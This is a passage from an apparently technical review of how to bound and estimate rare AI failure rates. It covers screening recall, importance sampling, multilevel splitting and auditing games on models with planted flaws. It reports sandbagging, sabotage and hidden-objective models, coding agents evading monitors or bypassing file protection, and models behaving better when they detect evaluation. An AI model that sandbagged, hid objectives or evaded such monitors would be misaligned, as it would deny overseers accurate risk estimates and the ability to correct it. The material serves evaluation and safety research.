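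Zero recall happens in practice. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. If the gate had perfect recall, this result would have put the defect rate below 3%. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't correct this estimate either, because the gate flagged nothing for it to scale up.

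In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125. None of these notes blocked anything, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Planting one obvious defect would have exposed this fault. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate with no flags cannot put a limit on the true rate without independent human data. A screen can do so if people have already measured its recall, because that measurement supplies the human data.

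If the screen finds some targets, the 3 rises to 4.7 for one confirmed target and to 14.4 for the eight in the running example. The company's best estimate of the rate is 1 in 10,000, but the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 5,500.

### When recall is uncertain

The simplest way to allow for uncertainty in recall is to use the lower end of its confidence interval. If the classifier caught 80 of 100 planted cases, the lower end is about 71%. With no findings in 100,000 transcripts, the upper limit on the rate is then 1 in 24,000, compared with 1 in 27,000 using 80%. Because either the recall interval or the rule of three could fail, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 92%.

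That covers only chance variation among the planted cases. A larger worry is that real cases are much harder to catch than planted ones. A Bayesian would assign this possibility a probability and combine it with the evidence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that real recall is 80%, and a 10% chance that the planted cases were misleading and real recall is 1%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that it considers only three true rates, all equally likely.

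If the rate is p and the recall is r, the probability of finding nothing in n transcripts is about exp(−npr). With a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 80%, the company expects eight findings in 100,000 transcripts and has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of none. At the same rate but with a recall of 1%, it expects 0.1 findings and has a 90% chance of none. To update its beliefs after finding nothing, the company multiplies the initial probability of each combination of rate and recall by the chance of no findings under that combination, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

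| True rate | Before the search | After finding nothing, if recall is certainly 80% | After finding nothing, if recall may be 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | almost 0% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 99.9% | 80% |

If the company starts with a 10% probability that its classifier's recall is only 1%, then even after a clean result there is a 20% chance that misbehaviour is at least ten times as common as the lowest rate considered. The company should also trust its classifier less after the clean result, because the probability that recall is only 1% rises to 36%. After a million transcripts without a finding, that probability would be above 99%, because a good classifier would almost certainly have found something at any of the three rates.

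That last result depends on the starting assumptions. If the company had allowed for a rate of zero, a long clean record would mostly have raised the probability that the rate is zero instead. The record alone is not enough to tell whether the AI system never misbehaves or the classifier never detects misbehavior. Testing the classifier on more realistic planted cases, or on real cases that came to light in another way, can settle which it is.

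### Repeated runs of the same prompts

The rule of three also assumes independent runs, but runs of the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups, here the prompts. It is zero if the prompt makes no difference, and one if all runs of each prompt have the same outcome.

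With m runs per prompt, n runs in total are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs, the *effective sample size*. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, has 2,400 runs, 20 for each prompt, and an intraclass correlation of 0.258. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the effective sample size is 407.

Suppose an evaluation for a rare failure had the same correlation and found no failures.

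| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 38 | 8% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 39 | 8% |
| 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 407 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Repeating prompts cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of prompts divided by ρ, the correlation between runs of the same prompt. Adding new prompts therefore helps much more than adding runs. Rerunning a classifier on the same item has the same limitation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

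If no run fails, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results, since every outcome is the same. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions, would be zero. Even with some failures, these errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns. The evaluator has to take ρ from a similar evaluation that produced failures, or report the limit for several values of ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that using an effective sample size in a binomial calculation is only an approximation.

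The same paper describes a developer's safety report in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a failure. If the prompts are independent, the share of prompts that produce a failure is between 0.33% and 3.09%. The developer sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts failed. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which matters more to users.

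Real sessions also cluster by user. In the study of coding agents, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review. Treating the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions as independent gives an interval of about 1.5% to 2.3% for the rate of severe cases, but without this user's sessions the rate might have been about 1%.

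### From test conditions to use

An upper limit on the failure rate applies to the mix of situations that the evaluator sampled. Suppose 3,000 independent runs without a failure put the rate below 0.1%. If 1% of real use is a kind of request that the evaluation never included, the system could fail on every such request without affecting the result. The limit for real use would then be about 1.1%.

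Failure rates can vary widely between situations. In the continuation audits described earlier, the rate of the behaviour tested ranged from 1% to 94%, depending on the scenario and the AI system. A single instruction can also change the rate. When Lim and Neo added an explicit ban on bypassing file protection to the project's instructions, two of the three systems stopped doing it, while Kimi K3 sometimes still did. A rate measured with the ban would therefore be too low for a company that doesn't have one. Tests would also understate the rate in use if a system recognised that it was being evaluated and behaved better as a result.

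Real sessions avoid artificial tasks, but the sample can still be unrepresentative. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that includes only sessions from developers who work in public repositories and chose to install a new logging tool. About 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own repository. The collection excludes sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced, so some of the worst sessions may be missing.

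The population also changes. Between April and September 2026, the number of repositories in SWE-chat grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%. A rate measured on one release may not hold for the next, let alone for companies with private code.

### Low rates and large numbers of sessions

Even if a limit from an evaluation also holds in deployment, a low rate per session can mean many failures, because the expected number is the rate multiplied by the number of sessions. An evaluation with no failures in 3,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would produce about 10,000 failures in ten million sessions. A rate of 1 in 3 million would still produce about three.

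For failures that must not happen even once, the relevant figure is the probability of at least one failure in N sessions, about 1 − exp(−Np), where p is the failure rate per session. To keep this probability below 5% over ten million sessions, p has to be below about 1 in 195 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 585 million independent runs without a failure, nearly 60 times the number of sessions they are meant to cover, and more if the check for failures sometimes misses one. Few evaluators could do that many runs, so for rates this low they need methods that do not depend on failures occurring in ordinary runs.

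## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Suppose an AI system fails once in a million runs, and an evaluator can do only 10,000 runs. There is a 99% chance that none of them will fail. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. To get a better estimate, the evaluator can measure how close the runs came to failing and extrapolate, or change the sampling so that failures become common and then correct for the change.

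### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, normally choosing each at random according to probabilities it has calculated. The same prompt can therefore fail in one run and not in the next. If p(x) is the probability that a run of prompt x fails, the overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the prompts that users send.

Failures that average 1 in a million runs can be distributed across prompts in very different ways. At one extreme, one prompt in a million always causes the failure and the others never do, so rerunning a prompt gives the evaluator no new information. The difficulty is finding the rare input. At the other extreme, every prompt causes the failure about once in a million runs, so the evaluator can use any prompt but has to find the rare output.

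Many prompts that look safe can, in rare cases, lead a model to produce harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

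An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very good judge makes some mistakes in 10,000 answers. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 alone would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of the requests. However, if false positives were equally likely for every request, Olmo's 17.9% implies a rate of at most about 2 in 100,000. If the judge was as reliable on Llama's answers, false positives can explain at most about a quarter of Llama's 74%.

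### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a test on a few prompts to forecast how likely the worst of many prompts is to produce a failure. The paper calls p(x), the probability that prompt x produces the failure, the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If the failure is a particular sentence, such as one line of dangerous instructions, the evaluator can calculate p(x) by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens, so a probability of 1 in a billion takes no more work to measure than one of 1 in 10.

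The forecast depends on the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the share S of prompts that score at least ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores, then extends the line to find the score that only one prompt in n would reach. That score is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

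The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth-highest is 10⁻⁶. The tenth-highest is roughly what the highest of 100 prompts would be, so going from 100 prompts to 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. The forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

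| Prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest probabilities. If the highest of the 1,000 had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would give about 1 in 3,000 for 100,000 prompts, 50 times lower. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

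Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and could check each forecast because they had calculated the probability for every prompt. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

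Some of the other forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

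Even when the worst prompt is unlikely to cause a failure, the total risk across many prompts can be high. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Users who adapt their prompts to the model's weaknesses would break that assumption. None of the forecasts extends more than three orders of magnitude beyond its sample, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would rely on the line staying straight far outside the tested range.

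Most failures, such as giving dangerous instructions, can take many forms, so the evaluator has to estimate p(x) by sampling. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but 500 outputs can't reliably measure a probability much below 1 in 500, so this test involved fairly common failures. They suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate small elicitation probabilities with less computation.

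### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a changed distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results back to the original. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives output y, and Q(y) the probability that the changed model does. Each failure receives the weight

w(y) = P(y) / Q(y),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of outputs sampled.

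Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in a million, and the evaluator changes the model so that it occurs in 10% of outputs. If every failing output has become 100,000 times as likely, each has a weight of 1/100,000. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from the changed model, about 100 are failures, and the estimate is

100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million.

The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 110 million runs for the same precision.

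In practice, weights are uneven. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance that leads to

relative standard error = √((1 − r + D) / (rn)),

where n is the number of outputs, r is the share of them that fail, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, all the weights are equal, so D is zero. The ideal changed model fails often, but keeps the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as the original.

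Long outputs make this hard, because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the changed model makes each token 10% more likely than the original, a 100-token output has a weight of about 1/14,000. In a 20,000-token agent session, even a difference of 0.1% per token would produce a weight of about 2 in a billion. Small differences between sessions could make some weights thousands of times larger than others.

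The most serious problem occurs when the changed model never produces one kind of failure. Suppose an agent can destroy a customer's data either by deleting files or by overwriting them, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million per run. The changed model deletes files in 10% of runs but never overwrites any. Each deletion has a weight of 1/200,000, so 1,000 runs give an estimate of about 1 in 2 million, which is half the true rate. The sample gives no sign of this error, because it contains about 100 failures with equal weights and the calculated standard error is only 9.5% of the estimate.

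Importance sampling is correct on average only if the changed model can produce every failure that the original can. Even then, a single estimate can be unreliable. Suppose the changed model does overwrite files, but only once in 100,000 runs. In 99% of samples of 1,000 runs, no overwriting occurs and the estimate is still half the truth. In the other 1%, a single case of overwriting, with a weight of 1/20, raises the estimate to about 50 times the truth. The real standard error is 500%, but 99 out of 100 evaluators would calculate one of about 9.5%.

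False alarms are also more damaging than usual. An ordinary output is about as likely under the changed model as under the original, so its weight is about 1. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary output among 1,000, the estimate rises by about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the true rate in the example. Someone should therefore read the flagged outputs, starting with the most heavily weighted.

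### Making a language model fail more often

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers outputs that only rare inputs produce. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input was random. Each input was a short string of tokens drawn independently from a source such as English text or Python code, and the rare event was that the model predicted a particular target token. Each method could run the model 65,536 times to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

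Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they pushed the model towards the target. The other moved through the possible inputs by replacing one token at a time, favouring changes that made the target more likely. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally. The better of these split each set of activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part. This yields about 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 runs.

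Importance sampling gave the most accurate results, and both approaches did better than direct sampling. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random makes the output's probability easy to estimate. A failure that depends on a secret password would be similarly hard to find by searching.

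Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to rare outputs. They used *activation steering* to make a model less safe. They took the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless examples and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing. They could also mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or steer only the first few tokens and let the original model finish. Both options keep the importance weights from varying too much. They selected the settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for the rest.

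The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for *sycophancy*, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and for invented facts. The gains were larger when these behaviors were rarer.

They then used the method to measure how much a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. A model wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, keeping essentially the same meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A very low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings.

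Angell and colleagues also found that estimates from 30% of these rewordings predicted the highest probabilities among the remaining 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so most of the 70% closely resembled some in the 30%, which made the test easier.

Activation steering requires examples of the failure, which are hard to obtain when the failure is very rare. *Iterative Unalignment*, the method of Yang and colleagues, avoids the need for examples by training the changed model on a substitute signal. If the failure is that an agent obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command, which can be measured in every run. The training repeatedly samples from the changed model, adjusts its parameters to strengthen the signal, and penalises large departures from the original model.

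The substitute signal does not have to be precise. If it also rises in runs where the agent deletes something harmless, the evaluator wastes some samples but can discard them. A signal that misses some real failures, such as an agent destroying data by overwriting it, is much worse, because training may then make those failures rarer and the penalty cannot reverse this.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one family of events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting training. With GPT-2 Small, each estimate for events rarer than 1 in 10 million used 128 samples after training. On average across those events, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the reference value. These estimates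 are imprecise, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly have contained no events.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, consider a developer who has fine-tuned a model to make some failure rarer. To make the failure common again, ALE reverses the change in token probabilities between the two versions, taking the model back to its earlier version and then past it.

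In one example, the researchers had trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without revealing information through timing. An ordinary equality check counted as a failure. They moved the model 4.5 steps beyond its earlier version, where one step is the size of the original change. At that setting, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. They chose the setting by measuring only how far the model's outputs had moved from the earlier version's, so nobody had to label any outputs in advance.

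ALE then makes two estimates from the same batch. One uses importance sampling. The other uses the token probabilities of the 124 failures to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with each step, and extrapolates back to the trained model, 5.5 steps away. Suppose the slope is 1.6 per step. The estimated rate is

(124/1,024) × exp(−1.6 × 5.5) ≈ 1 in 55,000.

A 10% error in the slope would change this result by a factor of 2.4. The extrapolation also assumes the slope stays constant over all 5.5 steps.

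Across 41 tests, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The rarest failures had a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Each estimate used at most about 1,000 labelled outputs, whereas direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code, where failures took a single form. For whole functions, failures took several forms that the changed model did not always reproduce, and importance sampling was sometimes wrong by a large factor, while extrapolation avoided those large errors.

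### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It requires a score that measures how close a run is to failing. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are increasing levels of the score s, and reaching L_K means failure, then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_K₋₁).

Six levels, each with a probability of 10% once a run has reached the previous one, make up an event with a probability of 1 in a million. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

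1. Draw 1,000 samples and score them.
2. Set the first level so that 10% of the samples reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again, and vary the copies at random without letting any fall below the level.
4. Repeat with a higher level until the samples reach the failure itself.
5. Multiply the shares that survived.

If the samples at each level were independent, 6,000 samples would give a standard error of about 23%, and direct sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that. In practice, copies resemble the survivors they came from, so the true error is larger. Splitting can also miss a kind of failure altogether. If an agent's runs look normal until it destroys the data, they will score low and the evaluator will discard them at the first level.

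Varying text slightly while keeping its score above a given level is difficult, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applies splitting to the model's activations, which are continuous numbers. It uses Wu and Hilton's test problem, and the score is the margin by which the model's output for the target token exceeds its output for every other token. The initial samples come from a distribution fitted to the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

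Fitting a distribution to the model's activations avoids the search for rare inputs, but it introduces other errors. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, where there were few activations to fit. Some extreme activations may not correspond to any possible text, so the method could count failures that no user could cause.

*Weighted ensembles* apply a similar idea to text while the model is still generating it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many outputs at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the partial outputs by how likely each seems to end in failure, judging this from the model's activations, for example. They then copy outputs in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the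 same.

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 outputs with a weight of 1/1,000 each, and at the first pause 10 of them look more likely to fail than the rest. The evaluator continues 500 copies of those 10 and 500 of the other outputs. The copies share the 10 outputs' total weight of 1%, so each copy has a weight of 0.002%. If five of the copies fail and none of the other outputs do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.002%, or 1 in 10,000.

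All the text comes from the original model, so the evaluator doesn't need to design a different distribution to sample from. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, and they report better efficiency than direct sampling on safety tests with small and large models. The evaluator can also reuse the same outputs for a different definition of failure, without a new search. But a single estimate can still be unreliable. If the groups are uninformative, most estimates will be zero and a few will be far too high. Five failures that descend from one partial output are also much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

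### Checking estimates against known probabilities

An importance sample that misses half of the failures looks the same as one that misses none, so the evaluator needs an outside check. Events whose probability is known independently provide one, as planted cases do in a screen. Researchers have obtained these known probabilities in different ways.

| Work | Models | Source of the reference values | Rarest events checked |
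|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 4.3 billion random inputs | 1 in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 10,000 outputs per prompt | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Events chosen because their probabilities can be estimated independently | 1 in a billion |
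| Reichherzer and colleagues | Trained versions of Qwen3-8B | Separate direct measurements | About 1 in 100,000 |

Checking an estimate takes a lot of computation because the evaluator has to learn both the true probability and how much the estimates vary when repeated. Yang and colleagues say this limited the size of the models they could study, so they checked the rarest events only on models far smaller than those that companies deploy.

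Reference values can be unreliable too. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated their main comparisons without the events whose reference values were least certain, and found that their method's advantage came mostly from rare events.

The problem is greater for Angell and colleagues, who used reference samples of 10,000 outputs. A request with a 1 in 10,000 probability of a harmful output produces one on average in a sample of that size, and the 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. They also left out requests whose reference sample contained no harmful output. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore had about a 10% chance of being included, and its reference value would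 then be at least ten times too high. The paper also lists an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is more than ten million times smaller than any probability that 10,000 outputs could confirm.

The comparison between methods also depends on how one penalises errors. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*. If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the loss is

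p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The error measure penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates, and it is infinite when the estimate is zero. Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the reference values. An evaluator facing an unknown failure would not have those values.

Parulekar and Liu propose a more general loss that does not need this adjustment:

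∫ from p to e of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. The table gives the loss for some typical errors with ε = 0, scaled so that it doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

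| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |

The choice of loss reversed the ranking of the two leading methods. With the balanced loss, activation-space splitting beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with their method of recombining activations on the two-layer model. With the Itakura–Saito loss, the recombination method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest events.

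The choice of loss can reverse which method scores better. Suppose method A's estimates are 10 times too low half the time and 10 times too high the other half, while method B's are always 30 times too high. A is better under the balanced loss, scoring 3.0 against about 7.3 for B, but B is better under the Itakura–Saito loss, scoring 2.4 against 4.1 for A. An evaluator deciding whether a system is safe to release may well prefer B, since an underestimate could lead to harm and an overestimate only to unnecessary caution.

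But B does better only because its estimates have a built-in safety margin, and the evaluator can add one to A's estimates too. If the evaluator multiplies A's estimates by 10, half of them are exactly right, half are 100 times too high, and A's Itakura–Saito loss falls to 1.8, which is lower than B's. To choose the right multiplier, the evaluator must know how far the method's estimates usually fall from the truth, which requires testing the method on events of known probability.

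An evaluator can run such a check on the system under test. As in a dilution series, the evaluator chooses several versions of the failure, from ones common enough to measure by direct sampling down to the rare one of interest, and compares the method's estimates with direct measurements wherever both are possible. The versions should resemble the real failure, because a method that correctly estimates how often a model writes a particular word may still miss some of the ways an agent could destroy data.

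Most of these methods also need access that outsiders rarely have. Activation steering and Iterative Unalignment require the model's parameters, and ALE requires the full token probabilities of two versions of the model. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts could still use the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues, if the riskiest prompts cause failures often enough to measure by repeated sampling.

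Even an unchecked importance sampling estimate can give a lower limit on the failure rate. The estimate is never negative, and on average it is no higher than the true rate, even if the changed model misses some kinds of failure. It therefore exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, provided that the evaluator fixed the changed model before drawing the sample and that every counted failure is real. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower limit with 95% confidence. For example, an estimate of 1 in a million is good evidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 20 million. The estimate gives no corresponding upper limit, because the evaluator cannot tell from the sample how many failures it missed. Only ordinary runs give an upper limit that needs no assumptions about the changed model.

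## Testing audits on models with planted flaws

All the methods so far need somebody to define the failure before the search begins. In an *audit* of an AI model, people or AI agents search for hidden faults without knowing which faults the model has, if any. To measure how often audits succeed, researchers plant a flaw in a model. Each planted case is then a model instead of a transcript, and recall is the share of flawed models whose flaw the auditors find.

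### How an auditing game works

Marks and colleagues proposed this kind of test, an *auditing game*, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A complete game has four steps.

1. One team trains a known flaw into a model and confirms that the model shows it.
2. The team adds models without the flaw, which serve as blanks.
3. Auditors who don't know which models are flawed investigate them with a fixed set of tools and a time limit.
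4. The auditors commit to an answer, and a referee compares it with the truth.

The scoring rule in the last step affects the result. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues let an AI auditor submit ten guesses and count a success if any of them describes the flaw. *Distill to Detect* (2026) audits each model in 30 sessions and counts a session as a success only if the final report names the exact hidden preference, such as a preference for owls, so a report that the model "seems biased" is a failure. Auditors in both studies were told that they were looking for a planted behaviour, and in the second they were also told that it was some kind of preference, hints that a real auditor does not have.

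Many auditing games do not test auditors on unaltered models. Marks and colleagues included none, and neither does AuditBench, so their results give recall but no false alarm rate. Reporting a flaw in every model would not lower an auditor's score.

### Games with human auditors

Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective. Anthropic has since released an open copy of the model for others to practise on.

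*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would raise false alarms as well as whether they could detect *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute received five models, two of which were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. They identified one sandbagger, but cleared the other and accused all three sound models.

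The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question and looked for an unusually large jump in its score. This exposed the sandbagger they had previously cleared, but they became less sure about the other one and still accused two of the sound models. They classified two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised the second sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points on the task where it underperformed, but the auditors had run out of time to try it.

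One of the sound models was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. (They may have exaggerated their confidence, since the rules required at least 90% to win.)

In an earlier practice game, the auditors caught one of two simpler sandbaggers and accused none of the three sound models. Those sound models had no quirks, while two of the sound models in the later game had harmless ones, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. Sound models serve as the blanks in an audit, and blanks that are too clean make the false alarm rate look too low, just as they do for a classifier. A US research programme tested detectors on clean and deliberately corrupted models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)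 Final Report* (2026) describes false alarms in that programme on clean models that had developed weaknesses like the planted ones by themselves.

The auditor did much better in a January 2026 game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two benign ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, starting from about 700 instructions. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. However, this was a relatively easy test because the saboteurs made no effort to hide.

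The agent's summary and average scores on their own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had detected sabotage by the other two in individual conversations but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them, just as a screen can lose a target after its first stage has caught it. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

### AI agents as auditors

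People can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as a tester likes. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent played the game designed by Marks and colleagues and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The success rate was 42% when researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

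Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. Anthropic describes using many agents, so probably either their failures were correlated or the step that combined their findings sometimes rejected the right answer. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its 42% success rate may be higher than it would achieve on a new model.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review its output. A third agent had the easier task of building a test for a behaviour that had been described to it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

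AuditBench is large enough to compare different kinds of flaws and tools. It has 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, producing 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

### Detection by strength, training and access

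A laboratory would present such results as a curve showing how detection rises with the amount of the target, but these games provide only scattered points on that curve.

Stronger flaws may be easier for audits to find. Using only ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In the sabotage game, the only saboteur the agent exposed by itself was the model trained on the most flagrant examples. In both comparisons, though, the flaws also differed in ways other than strength.

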